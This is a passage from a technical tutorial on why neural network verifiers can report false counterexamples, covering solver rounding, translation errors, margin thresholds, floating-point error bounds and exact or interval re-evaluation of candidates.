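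Jia and Rinard reported in 2020 that exact or conservative mixed-integer solvers existed but had limited performance, and that nobody had applied them to neural network verification. Exact arithmetic is much more practical for a single input. Murray re-verified every counterexample in exact arithmetic, independently of the search that found it, in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). The same paper describes computing a quantity needed for its proofs in exact rational arithmetic as prohibitively slow at scale.

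### Rounding that builds up during the search

The simplex method, which many verifiers use for the linear part of the problem, can also produce values that satisfy the solver's equations but no longer satisfy the network's.

The simplex method keeps a table of equations, the *tableau*, which expresses some variables (the *basic* ones) in terms of the rest. In each step, called a pivot, it solves one equation for a different variable and substitutes the result into all the others. Suppose the tableau contains

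$$x_1 = 0.000001\,x_2 + x_3 .$$

Solving for $x_2$ gives $x_2 = 1{,}000{,}000\,x_1 - 1{,}000{,}000\,x_3$, so an error of $10^{-16}$ in $x_1$ becomes an error of $10^{-10}$ in $x_2$. The new coefficients also contain rounding errors, and later pivots use those coefficients. Katz and colleagues say that a large network can require millions of pivots. They avoided pivots that divide by extremely small numbers, which is a standard precaution.

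Reluplex also measured the accumulated error directly. It kept the initial tableau $T_0$, whose equations come straight from the network. To measure the error, it inserted the current values of the initially non-basic variables into those equations, calculated what each initially basic variable should be, and compared the results with the solver's values $\alpha$:

$$\text{error} = \sum_{x_i \in \mathcal{B}_0} \Big|\, \alpha(x_i) - \sum_{x_j \notin \mathcal{B}_0} T_{0,ij}\,\alpha(x_j) \Big| ,$$

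where $\mathcal{B}_0$ is the set of variables that were basic at the start. Reluplex calculated this sum in 64-bit arithmetic after every 5,000 pivots. If it exceeded $10^{-6}$, Reluplex rebuilt the tableau. It went back to $T_0$ and took a short sequence of pivots to the same set of basic variables that the search had reached. The rebuilt tableau still contains rounding errors, but fewer, because it takes far fewer pivots to produce. Most of the experiments needed at most two of these repairs.

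General-purpose solvers have similar safeguards. AIMMS's *Check Frequency* documents a solver option for a test that runs every 60 iterations by default. The test measures the largest violation of any linear constraint, and the solver recalculates the basic variables if that violation is too large. Reluplex used the sum of the violations instead.

Katz and colleagues state that the repair increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness. A candidate might still fail for two reasons. First, the search can stop up to 4,999 pivots after the last measurement, unless the solver measures again before it answers. Second, an error below the threshold can grow on its way to the output. If later layers magnify a unit's value 1,000 times, an error of $10^{-6}$ in that unit becomes 0.001 at the output, ten times the competition's limit for a near miss. According to Jia and Rinard,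 both Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks in earlier studies.

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own linear solver. The current version adds no equations to the tableau after setting it up. It represents case splits as changes to the variables' bounds, so it does not have to recompute the tableau from scratch at each split. Wu and colleagues made this change for speed, and it cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. They do not mention a periodic measurement or repair like the one in Reluplex, but this is only weak evidence that Marabou lacks one, since a short system description can leave out numerical safeguards. Marabou can also use an external linear solver, and its accuracy then depends partly on that solver's safeguards. Marabou now produces proof certificates, but only for unsat answers, so they do not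 protect against spurious counterexamples.

A linear gap in a candidate that satisfies the solver's current equations is the sign of accumulated rounding. The gap also depends on the search path, so it usually changes or disappears when a different random seed leads to different pivots. Marabou's portfolio mode makes this easy to try because it runs the same query several times with different seeds. The remedy is to recalculate the tableau from the original equations and continue the search from there. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) describes rounding as a threat to the reliability of verification in general and proposes constraint programming as a sound alternative to current solvers.

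### A mistranslated network or specification

A solver can work correctly and still return a spurious counterexample if it is given the wrong network. Suppose a translator drops the bias of −0.04 from $y = 5\max(x,0) - 0.04$. Every input between −2 and −1 then gives 0 in the translated network, which meets the condition $y \ge 0$, so the solver correctly reports sat. The replay gives −0.04, as it did for the candidate that came from the solver's tolerance, but the gaps differ. The tolerance produced a ReLU gap of 0.01 and no linear gap, while the missing bias produces no ReLU gap and a linear gap of 0.04 at the output.

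Real tools have translation bugs. In February 2024, Matthew Daggitt, one of Marabou's developers, reported on its *Issues* page that its C++ and Python code read the same small ONNX file differently. The file contains a max-pooling layer, which takes the largest value in each patch of an image. If the two readings describe different functions, at least one is wrong, and a counterexample could then depend on which interface the user chose.

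After reading the file, a solver usually simplifies the query, which can introduce more mistakes. Marabou adds helper variables for each activation constraint, tightens bounds repeatedly, and replaces an activation with a linear equation if the bounds leave only one case. If one of those bounds is wrong, the solver may treat a ReLU as always on when it can be off.

A solver can also misread the specification. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax or standard parser, so each tool had its own, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. A parser that reads $y < -4$ as $y \le -4$ turns the toy network's query from unsat to sat, and a checker that reads the inequality correctly then rejects the solver's answer, (2, 2). This error doesn't show up in either gap, because the parser changed only the property, not the network. VNN-LIB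 2.0 has a formal grammar and comes with parsers for several programming languages, which should make such differences rarer.

The best test for a mistranslated network is to compare the outputs of the solver's version and the original at several ordinary inputs. A translation error does not depend on the search, so it often appears far from any boundary, and tighter tolerances do not remove it. Marabou's `evaluateWithMarabou` function fixes the input and has the solver compute the output. It returns no value if the solver finds the resulting constraints contradictory. A network has an output at every valid input, so a contradiction there indicates a faulty encoding or a numerical failure.

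Random inputs and the failed candidate itself are better test inputs than the all-ones image in Marabou's documentation. Testing with the all-ones image would reveal a missing bias but not a translator that swaps the image's rows and columns, because the image looks the same after the swap.

Marabou can evaluate individual inputs, but it does so on a network it infers from the translated constraints. Checking a counterexample this way could detect errors from relaxation, tolerances or rounding, but not a bias missing from the translation. ACT, another tool in the 2026 competition, runs sampled inputs and tests whether the results fall within its calculated bounds. This can reveal a faulty bound calculation, but it can reveal a faulty translation only if the runs use the original network.

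The only real fix is to correct the translator and rerun every query that used it. Rerunning matters more for unsat answers than for sat answers, because replaying on the network exposes a false counterexample but not a false proof.

### Mistakes in the output file

Finally, the solver may find a real violation but write down a different input. A tool that renumbers its variables, as Marabou does, can assign one input's value to another or leave out a constant when it maps them back. It can also write a value in the wrong units, such as an aircraft's speed in metres per second when the network expects a value scaled to lie near zero. Agate's invalid witnesses in 2026 came from errors in writing out the input.

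Running the original network on both the input in the solver's memory and the input read back from the file tests for such a mistake. If the first run shows the violation and the second does not, the fault is in writing or reading the file, not in the search, so no further solving is necessary. A verifier can perform this test automatically by reading back its own file before it answers, which takes one or two runs of the network.

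### What to do after a failed candidate

A failed replay removes the evidence for sat, but it is not evidence that the property holds (unsat). For the toy network, the relaxed candidate (0, 0) failed the replay, but (2, 2) violated the same property. A solver usually stops at the first solution it finds, so when it reports a candidate, it may not have explored most of the search tree.

SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, samples and optimises the network's outputs, and it answers unsat if the range of outputs it has found does not reach the violation. The real range may be wider, so the tool may have missed a violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

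**Answering unknown** is always safe because the verifier makes no claim it cannot support, but it gives up completeness on that query, even if more time would have settled it. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in the same competition, runs a gradient attack, then computes bounds, and answers unknown if neither settles the query. It does not present relaxed solutions as counterexamples, so it needs no procedure for handling them.

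Continuing the search can preserve completeness. If the candidate came from a relaxation, the solver splits on a ReLU with a large gap. There are only finitely many combinations of on and off ReLUs, so in exact arithmetic the search must eventually end. If the solver has fixed every ReLU and the candidate still fails, there is nothing left to split, and the remaining linear program has a solution only because of the tolerance or rounding. The solver can set this case aside and search the others, answering sat if it finds a real counterexample. If it finds none, it may answer unsat only after proving that the case it set aside has no solution, for example by using exact arithmetic on that one linear program. Otherwise it must answer unknown.

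A local search from a near miss looks for a real violation a short distance away. The margin changes linearly with the input as long as no ReLU switches. Suppose the margin is −0.00001, and the absolute values of its slopes with respect to all the inputs add up to 20. Moving every input by 0.0000005 in the direction that increases the margin raises it by 0.00001, to zero, and a slightly larger step makes it positive.

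This works only if the inputs can move in the favourable direction without leaving the region. Linear solvers tend to return corner points, where many inputs are already at the edge and that direction may point outwards. If it does for every input that affects the margin, only switching a ReLU can help. A local search takes little compute and can turn an undecided query into a confirmed sat, but its failure doesn't prove the query unsat, so the verifier still needs one of the other responses.

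Jia and Rinard started from an image that was barely safe according to the verifier and ran a very fine local search around it, changing patches by random amounts of up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per pixel for up to 1,000 rounds. At that scale, the search can find a violation because of rounding in the network's own execution. Such a violation is real for that particular implementation but may not exist when the network is computed in exact real arithmetic.

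**Asking for a margin of at least $t$** changes the query so that the solver has to find a clear violation. The condition $m(x) \ge 0$ becomes

$$m(x) \ge t, \qquad t > 0 .$$

If the solver's calculated margin is off by at most $e$, and $t$ is larger than $e$, then the real margin of any candidate is at least $t - e$, which is positive. The candidate should pass the replay, provided $t$ also allows for rounding when the network runs. In the example with loose bounds, the solver could overstate $y$ by up to 0.05, so $t = 0.06$ is enough. The highest output the solver can report is 0.01, which is below $t$, so the false counterexample disappears.

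Jia and Rinard point out that any verifier can handle a shifted margin, because the shift amounts to changing the biases of the network's last layer. For a robustness query, adding $t$ to the bias of the correct class lowers every margin by exactly $t$. But a very small $t$ can be lost to rounding. If the bias is 10 and the file stores 32-bit floats, adding $10^{-7}$ leaves it unchanged, because neighbouring floats in that range are about $10^{-6}$ apart. Writing $t$ into the specification avoids this if the solver works in 64-bit arithmetic. If the specification has several inequalities, each one needs a $t$ suited to its scale.

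The verifier can no longer find violations with a margin smaller than $t$. If the toy network's violation is defined as $y \le -4$, the inputs (2, 2) and (−2, −2) are counterexamples with a margin of exactly zero. For any positive $t$, the solver returns unsat on the modified query, which shows only that no violation has a margin of $t$ or more.

A second query with the threshold at $-t$ recovers some of the unsat answers. If even $m(x) \ge -t$ has no solution, then every output is safe by a margin of more than $t$, and a solver error smaller than $t$ cannot hide a violation. Together, the two queries give the following results.

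| Is there an input with $m(x) \ge t$? | Is there an input with $m(x) \ge -t$? | Answer to the original query |
|---|---|---|
| sat | not needed | sat, once the replay confirms it |
| unsat | unsat | unsat |
| unsat | sat | unknown, because the largest margin is close to zero |

These conclusions depend on a reliable limit on the solver's error. Jia and Rinard chose $3 \times 10^{-6}$ by experiment to allow for numerical error in MIPVerify. That value would be far too small for the network with bounds of ±1000, and no small value of $t$ can make up for an incorrectly translated network.

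A user can estimate the size of the worst violation by repeating the query with different thresholds, halving the remaining interval each time. Narrowing an interval of width 1 to less than $10^{-7}$ takes 24 queries. Some of these may be very slow, since Jia and Rinard found that the mixed-integer solver often slowed down drastically when an image was close to the boundary between robust and non-robust. Strong, Julian and colleagues (2020) extended Marabou to search for the largest value of an output directly, and compared this with repeated halving and with MIPVerify. Searching directly for the largest margin also avoids choosing $t$ in advance, but the user still has to run the network on the input the search returns.

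## How small a margin is too small to trust

The margin computed in a replay differs slightly from the margin of the real-arithmetic network, because almost every operation rounds its result. Whether the difference matters depends on the claim. If the claim is about the network as the reference execution runs it, the sign of the computed margin is enough to check it, because the system acts on those outputs. Murray points out that a classifier compares its outputs without subtracting them, so the comparison adds no further error. But most verifiers' claims are about the real-arithmetic network, and a checker can't test those without a limit on how far rounding can have moved the margin.

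### Rounding error in one weighted sum

Most of the work in a network consists of weighted sums $s = \sum w_i x_i$, also called dot products. Each multiplication or addition multiplies its exact result by some factor $1+\delta$ with $|\delta| \le u$. If the computer adds $n$ products from left to right, the first product passes through one multiplication and $n-1$ additions, so it collects $n$ such factors. Later products collect fewer. Together, $n$ factors can change a product by a relative amount of at most

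$$\gamma_n = \frac{nu}{1-nu}, \qquad \text{provided } nu < 1 .$$

The computed sum $\hat s$ therefore satisfies

$$|\hat s - s| \;\le\; \gamma_n \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i x_i| .$$

The right-hand side contains the sum of the absolute values, which can be much larger than $s$ itself when positive and negative products cancel.

Suppose a margin is computed as a sum with $n = 1000$ terms whose absolute values add up to 50. In 32-bit arithmetic, $\gamma_n$ is about $6.0 \times 10^{-5}$, so the error is at most 0.003. In 64-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about $5.6 \times 10^{-12}$. A computed margin of 0.0001 is therefore large enough to establish the true sign in 64-bit arithmetic, but not in 32-bit.

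A robustness margin is the difference between two scores. Each score is computed as its own sum, with any bias counted as one more term, and the rounding errors in the two sums need not cancel. If the absolute values of the terms add up to 50 in each sum, the margin's error in 32-bit arithmetic is at most 0.006.

The bound holds for any order of addition, so it doesn't depend on how a library arranges an ordinary dot product. Faster convolution algorithms such as Winograd's rearrange the multiplications as well and need a bound of their own. The bound also assumes that no result overflows. (Extremely small results add an absolute error, but in 32-bit arithmetic this is normally about $2^{-150}$ per multiplication.)

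In 16-bit arithmetic the bound can fail altogether. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so with $u = 2^{-11}$, $nu$ is 1.5. Murray uses the slightly smaller expression $(1+u)^n - 1$, which still gives a value, about 3.5, but an error limit of 3.5 times the sum of the absolute values is too large to be useful.

### Worst-case and typical error

The error reaches 0.003 only if almost every operation rounds by the largest possible amount and in the same direction. In practice some results round up and others down, so much of the error cancels. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, describe a system for checking neural network results computed on someone else's hardware, and they use a second bound that takes this into account. If rounding errors are independent and average to zero, then with a confidence of at least 99.93%, $\gamma_n$ can be replaced by approximately

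$$4u\sqrt{n} .$$

For the sum above this gives 0.0004, about an eighth of the worst case, which still leaves the margin of 0.0001 undecided. Rounding errors in a real run depend on the data and on each other, so the smaller bound is a good estimate but doesn't prove anything about a particular input.

Measured errors are even smaller. Yao and colleagues ran several large models, including the language model Qwen3-8B and the image classifier ResNet-152, on four types of GPU and compared the results of each operation. Typical differences were between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. For the transformers, the type of network used in language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds. These figures may be somewhat too low, because comparing GPUs doesn't reveal errors they share. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic*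 (2024) also states that worst-case analysis dramatically overestimates the error of large low-precision computations.

Yao and colleagues showed how loose the worst-case bounds are by letting an attacker change the result of every operation by any amount within its bound. On BERT-large, a text classifier, the attacker could force a chosen wrong label in 58.6% of attempts when that label's score was already among the closest to the top score. Under the bound based on $\sqrt{n}$, the attacker never succeeded on this model. On Qwen3-8B, switching from the worst-case bound to the $\sqrt{n}$ bound reduced the success rate from 12.6% to 2.4%.

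A checker that uses worst-case bounds on a deep network will therefore mark many margins as undecided even though rounding would never have flipped them. This does little harm, because the checker can repeat the calculation more precisely.

### How error passes through the layers

From the second layer on, the inputs to each weighted sum already contain errors. Let $D_\ell$ be a limit on the total error in the outputs of layer $\ell$, measured as a Euclidean distance. Murray calculates it from the previous layer's limit:

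$$D_\ell = \alpha_\ell\, D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell , \qquad D_0 = 0 .$$

The factor $\alpha_\ell$ is the most the layer can magnify a difference in its inputs. It is close to the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The term $\beta_\ell$ covers the layer's own rounding and grows with the size of the values it handles. $D_0$ is zero because the network receives an exact floating-point input. A ReLU adds nothing because it doesn't round and can't push two values further apart.

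Suppose each layer adds a fresh error of $10^{-6}$ and magnifies incoming errors by 3. After eight layers the limit is

$$10^{-6} \times (1 + 3 + 9 + \dots + 3^7) \approx 0.0033 ,$$

although the fresh errors add up to only 0.000008. Two thirds of the total comes from the first layer, whose error the other seven magnify. This is pessimistic in a new way, because it assumes that the error always points in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

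El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, follow the error unit by unit instead. In their analysis, the relative error of a weighted sum is proportional to its condition number,

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum |w_i x_i|}{\left|\sum w_i x_i\right|} .$$

If the products are 25 and −24.5, the sum is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 99, so a relative error of $10^{-7}$ in the inputs can become $10^{-5}$ in the result. To make networks more efficient to run, El arar and colleagues compute each layer in low precision, estimate the condition numbers, and recompute only the sensitive sums in higher precision. Running everything in higher precision is simpler for a single replay, but the condition numbers can still help find the unit responsible for an unusually large error.

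### The three-way rule

Let $\hat m$ be the computed margin, $m$ the margin of the real-arithmetic network at the same input, and $E$ a proven upper bound on $|\hat m - m|$. The candidate falls into one of three cases.

| Computed margin | Real-arithmetic network at this input |
|---|---|
| $\hat m > E$ | violates the property |
| $\hat m < -E$ | does not violate the property |
| $-E \le \hat m \le E$ | undecided |

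A small example shows why $E$ matters more than the size of the margin. A network computes

$$y = 2^{24} x_1 + x_2 - 2^{24} x_3 - 0.5 ,$$

and the violation is $y \ge 0$. At the input (1, 1, 1) the exact output is 0.5, a violation. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding from left to right, the second term disappears when the computer rounds $2^{24} + 1$ to $2^{24}$, and the output is −0.5. The replay rejects a real counterexample by a margin that looks comfortable. But the four terms have absolute values that add up to about $2^{25}$, so $E$ is about 8, and the rule correctly gives "undecided". In 64-bit arithmetic the output is 0.5 and $E$ is about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, which confirms the violation.

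A candidate that is undecided only for the network in real arithmetic may still be a violation for the network as executed. If the replay gives a margin of +0.0000001, the reference execution breaks the property at that input, and anyone who deploys exactly that software has a real failure.

$E$ has to be calculated for each network, because no fixed number works for all of them. Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST classifier and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In real arithmetic the change makes almost no difference. But 32-bit floats near a million are 1/16 apart, and the rounding errors in the output layer's sums scale with these large values. The rounding error in the outputs grew about a millionfold, while accuracy on test images fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. A tolerance that suited the original network would be far too small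 for this one, although the two look the same to a user.

In a related trick, Jia and Rinard built a network whose rounding errors matter only at a scale of $10^{-7}$, then multiplied its outputs by $10^7$ and clipped them to between −2 and 2. The resulting scores look ordinary, but rounding can change them by whole units. Spreading the multiplication over several layers makes it harder to notice.

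### Settling the undecided cases

The easiest next step is to replay the candidate in 64-bit arithmetic. Every 32-bit float is also a 64-bit float, so the stored weights and the input carry over exactly. The limit on rounding error shrinks by a factor of about 500 million. Every layer has to run in 64 bits, since any layer left in 32 bits reintroduces its larger rounding error. Constants must also come from the stored 32-bit values, not from decimal text.

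The second run also measures how far rounding moved the 32-bit result:

$$|\hat m_{32} - m| \;\le\; |\hat m_{32} - \hat m_{64}| + E_{64} .$$

If the two runs give 0.000100 and 0.000098, and $E_{64}$ is $10^{-11}$, the 32-bit margin is wrong by only about 0.000002, even if the worst-case limit on its error was 0.003. Murray applies this idea one layer earlier, to the values that enter the output layer.

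Using 64-bit precision is not always enough. Murray also found inputs at which 64-bit rounding changes the classification, even though a certificate calculated for real arithmetic rules out such a change. The distances involved were between $10^{-16}$ and $5 \times 10^{-15}$.

**Interval arithmetic** makes a separate formula for $E$ unnecessary. The computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each value, and always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. With three significant digits, the product $1.23 \times 4.56 = 5.6088$ becomes the interval from 5.60 to 5.61. Subtracting 5.59 gives 0.01 to 0.02, so the result is certainly positive. Subtracting 5.61 instead gives −0.01 to 0, so the sign is undecided.

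The intervals can grow quickly because the method doesn't track how values are related. If $x$ lies between 5.60 and 5.61, interval arithmetic gives $x - x$ as anything from −0.01 to 0.01. The same happens when one hidden unit feeds two scores that the checker then subtracts. The checker can avoid this in the last layer by subtracting the two sets of output weights first and calculating one sum from the differences. In each earlier layer, the width can grow by a factor as large as the sum of the absolute weights into a unit. If that sum is 100, a width of $10^{-16}$ can become 0.0001 after six layers.

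**Exact rational evaluation** always settles the sign for a ReLU network, even if the margin is exactly zero. Each finite float is a whole number times a power of two, so the weights, biases and inputs are exact fractions. Sums and products of fractions are fractions, and a ReLU only compares a fraction with zero. In the running example, with $y = \max(x, 0) - b$, the candidate just below 0.1 gives

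$$y = \frac{13421772 - 13421773}{2^{27}} = -\frac{1}{2^{27}} ,$$

with no error to allow for.

In exact arithmetic, each layer adds at most 149 binary places to the numbers, because every 32-bit float is a multiple of $2^{-149}$. Murray's MNIST network has eight hidden layers and about 216,000 weights. Its exact outputs need at most 1,490 binary places, and an ordinary computer can do the roughly 216,000 multiplications in seconds. For a network with billions of multiplications per input, exact evaluation may be too slow even for one candidate.

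Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library with exact inference, so a checker who wants to refute a claim about the deployed network still needs to run the counterexample through it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. When Murray re-checked counterexamples, he used exact arithmetic to confirm the distance between the two images and the result of the certificate's own test, but he took the labels from the floating-point execution.

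Sigmoid and softmax rule out exact evaluation because both use the exponential function, and $e^x$ is irrational for every nonzero fraction $x$. The square roots in some normalisation layers cause the same difficulty. A checker can instead calculate an interval guaranteed to contain each exponential, and increase the precision until the sign of the margin is clear. If the margin is exactly zero, this process may never end.

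Library functions are less accurate than single additions and need their own error limits, which Yao and colleagues take from the GPU manufacturer's documentation. In their analysis, softmax first subtracts the largest score $x_{\max}$ from each score $x$, which causes an absolute error of at most $u(|x| + |x_{\max}|)$. The exponential turns this into a relative error of about the same size. For a score of 20 and a largest score of 30, the limit is $50u$, or about 0.000003 in 32-bit arithmetic, not counting the errors from the exponential itself, the sum and the division.

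A softmax in the last layer is often harmless, though. It never changes the order of the scores in exact arithmetic, so if the property depends only on which class scores highest, the checker can leave the softmax out and compare the scores that enter it. If the property sets a probability threshold, such as "at least 0.9", the checker still has to compute the exponentials.

Designers can also prevent undecided margins by restricting activations to multiples of some $s_0$ and weights to multiples of some $s_1$, as Jia and Rinard suggest. Every exact output is then a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If $s_0 s_1$ is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each computed output to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value.

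### Certifying a whole region despite rounding

The three-way rule covers one input. Extending it to a region requires a limit on how quickly the margin can change. A Lipschitz constant $L$ provides this limit, since moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the margin by at most $Ld$. Lipschitz-based certification uses this bound to prove robustness with little computation. Suppose $m_j(x)$ is the lead of rival class $j$ over the predicted class, and $L_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of $m_j$. If $m_j(x) + L_j\,\epsilon < 0$ for every rival class $j$, then no input within $\epsilon$ of $x$ changes the label.

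These constants usually overestimate how sensitive a network is, but the slack doesn't always absorb rounding errors. Murray tested this on a certifier that calculates in exact arithmetic and comes with a machine-checked proof of correctness. For each of three image classifiers, a search found 30 inputs with false certificates. The certifier declared these inputs robust, but the 32-bit network gave a different label to another input within the certified distance. The distances were tiny, between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. On ordinary test images at the usual values of $\epsilon$, a second search found no false certificates for these networks. For the versions with large added biases, it found 24 for MNIST, 204 for the clothing images of Fashion MNIST, and 370 for CIFAR-10. The search can miss some, so the true numbers may be higher.

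Murray's remedy is to add the rounding error to the test:

$$\hat m_j(x) + L_j\,\epsilon + E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}} < 0 .$$

Two error terms are necessary because a network in floating point has no Lipschitz constant. Rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The Lipschitz bound therefore has to be applied in real arithmetic. Converting the computed margin at $x$ to real arithmetic can change it by up to $E_{\text{centre}}$, moving to another input within $\epsilon$ can change it by up to $L_j\,\epsilon$, and converting back to floating point can change it by up to $E_{\text{ball}}$. The term $E_{\text{centre}}$ also serves as $E$ in the three-way rule when someone replays $x$ alone.

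Murray tried the method on six fully connected ReLU networks with five to twelve hidden layers. The data were the three image collections, HIGGS (particle-physics measurements), and two versions of EMNIST (handwritten characters). The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified as robust for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Network | Rounding ignored | Worst-case bounds | Bounds tightened by a 64-bit run |
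|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

Allowing for rounding makes little difference except on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the loss there to the inputs. CIFAR-10 images have many pixels and therefore a large total length, about 207 times $\epsilon$, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network. Larger inputs produce larger rounding errors, and these matter more when $\epsilon$ is small because the other terms in the test are then small too. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point.

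Allowing for rounding eliminated no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certified nothing. The method also rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. Murray used a machine to check the theory's proofs but not the Python program that runs the test, so a programming error could still produce a false certificate.

The method covers only activations that add no rounding of their own, such as ReLU, which excludes sigmoid and tanh.

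Murray also ran ERAN, an older verifier that allows for floating-point error. Its 32-bit GPU analysis uses interval arithmetic throughout. On four of five image networks, at most 0.02% of the test images were both correctly classified and verified, even though ERAN had an easier task because its regions lay inside Murray's. This result shows the interval growth described above on a practical scale.

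### What a near miss tells an analyst

A Lipschitz constant also gives a minimum distance from a near miss to the nearest violation. The margin has to rise from $m$ to at least zero, and it can rise by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so the violation is at least

$$\frac{|m|}{L}$$

away. For $m = -10^{-6}$ and $L = 10$, this is $10^{-7}$. The result is only a minimum, and the nearest violation may be much further off, outside the input region, or nowhere at all.

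The nearest violation can lie outside the input region, as it does in this example with the toy network $y = -|x_1 + x_2|$ and both inputs between −2 and 2. Suppose a violation is any output $y \le -4.000001$. At (2, 2) the output is −4, so the margin is $-10^{-6}$. The nearest violation is at (2.0000005, 2.0000005), just beyond the corner of the region, and the query is unsat.

For a case where no violation exists anywhere, take

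$$y = \max(x, 0) - \max(x - 1, 0) ,$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. If the violation is $y \ge 1.000001$, every input above 1 is a near miss, and no input of any size violates the property.

The formula uses the margin of the real-arithmetic network. If the analyst knows only a computed margin with error limit $E$, the guaranteed distance falls to $(|\hat m| - E)/L$. When $E$ exceeds $|\hat m|$, the formula guarantees no distance, so the analyst should first replay a near miss in 64-bit arithmetic. Overestimating $L$ also shrinks the guaranteed distance by the same factor. On Murray's networks, simple formulas overestimated the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16, which made the product over all layers, and so $L$, between $10^4$ and $10^{10}$ times too large.

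A near miss is still a good place to start a local search. Jia and Rinard's search found a violation in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and software they tried. It succeeded in all 35 cases where the correct class led by less than $8.3 \times 10^{-7}$, though in 18 of these rounding had already changed the label before the search began. The largest lead among its successes was 0.00032, more than three times the competition's tolerance for near misses. Jia and Rinard deliberately chose regions at the edge of robustness, so these inputs are not typical.

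This result also shows why an analyst should be cautious about an unsat answer for a region with a near miss. The verifier had declared all these regions free of violations, which may have been correct in real arithmetic. But if the largest margin in a region is closer to zero than the combined error of the verifier and the running network, the answer can depend on rounding, and a different machine may give a different result.

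### Should a near miss count as a failure?

A safety engineer might object that this precision doesn't matter, because a network that comes within 0.0001 of violating a safety property has failed, whatever the sign of the margin. Nobody would approve a bridge that could hold only a millionth more than its rated load. People usually choose round numbers for the limits of the input region, sensors are far less accurate than $10^{-7}$, and software updates change the rounding.

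The argument is right that someone who wants a safety margin of $t$ should require $m(x) < -t$ throughout the region. A near miss with $|m| \le t$ then violates this stricter requirement. Murray's results suggest that a buffer large enough to cover rounding is practical for many networks, since on five of the six it reduced the share of certified inputs by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points, even with worst-case bounds.

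To count near misses as violations and treat networks equally, the engineer has to run the query with the threshold at $-t$. If the checker relabels near misses after the search, one network might fail because its solver happened to stop at a near miss, and another might pass with hundreds that no solver reported.

A fixed threshold on the output is also unreliable, because rescaling the scores changes the margin $m$ without changing any decision. Rescaling leaves the distance $|m|/L$ unchanged, because it multiplies $m$ and $L$ by the same factor.

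The distance $|m|/L$ can also be compared with sensor error. If a sensor is accurate to 0.001 and $|m|/L$ is 0.01, sensor error cannot turn this input into a violation. If $|m|/L$ is $10^{-7}$, it might, and the engineer should enlarge the region by the sensor's error and run the verifier again. This may not be a concern for digital images. Neighbouring brightness levels are 1/255 apart, so a violation $10^{-7}$ away from an image is usually not an image that a camera could produce. The concern remains for physical measurements such as speed or distance if the system passes them on as ordinary floating-point numbers, which are spaced much more closely.

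Neither kind of buffer guarantees anything if its size is a guess. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a network for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and then claiming robustness for 0.09999, because the verifier's error could be larger than the difference.

Even a very small margin is enough to check the counterexample behind a solver's sat answer, provided the evaluation is exact. If exact evaluation gives a margin of $-10^{-6}$, the real-arithmetic network satisfies the property at that input, so the input is not a counterexample. An engineer can reject the network because the margin is too small and still record that nobody has found a violation.

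## Why the same input can pass on one machine and fail on another

An input has one margin under exact evaluation but can have several in floating point. Two computers can run the same network file on the same input, both with correct 32-bit arithmetic, and return slightly different outputs. When the margin is close to zero, a counterexample can hold on one computer and fail on the other.

### Addition depends on the order

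In real arithmetic the order of a sum makes no difference. In floating point it can, because the computer rounds after every addition. With 32-bit numbers,

$$(2^{24}+1)-2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24}-2^{24})+1 = 1 .$$

The first sum loses the 1 to rounding. In the second, the large numbers cancel first and nothing needs rounding.

The earlier network $y = 2^{24}x_1 + x_2 - 2^{24}x_3 - 0.5$, with the violation $y \ge 0$, adds these same numbers and its bias of −0.5 at the input (1, 1, 1). The first order gives a margin of −0.5 and the second gives +0.5. Four numbers can be added two at a time in 15 ways, counting $a + b$ and $b + a$ as the same, and here those 15 ways produce four different results.

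| Result in 32-bit arithmetic | Number of orders | One such order |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | $((2^{24}+1)-2^{24})-0.5$ |
| 0 | 6 | $(2^{24}+1)+(-2^{24}-0.5)$ |
| 0.5 (exact) | 4 | $((2^{24}-2^{24})+1)-0.5$ |
| 1 | 4 | $(2^{24}-0.5)+(1-2^{24})$ |

Fourteen of the 15 orders show a violation. If the condition were $y > 0$, only eight would.

The weights in this example are unusually large, and ordinary networks show much smaller differences. But the sums in ordinary networks can also be done in far more orders. Ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways, and a unit in an image classifier may add thousands of numbers.

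### What changes the order or the precision

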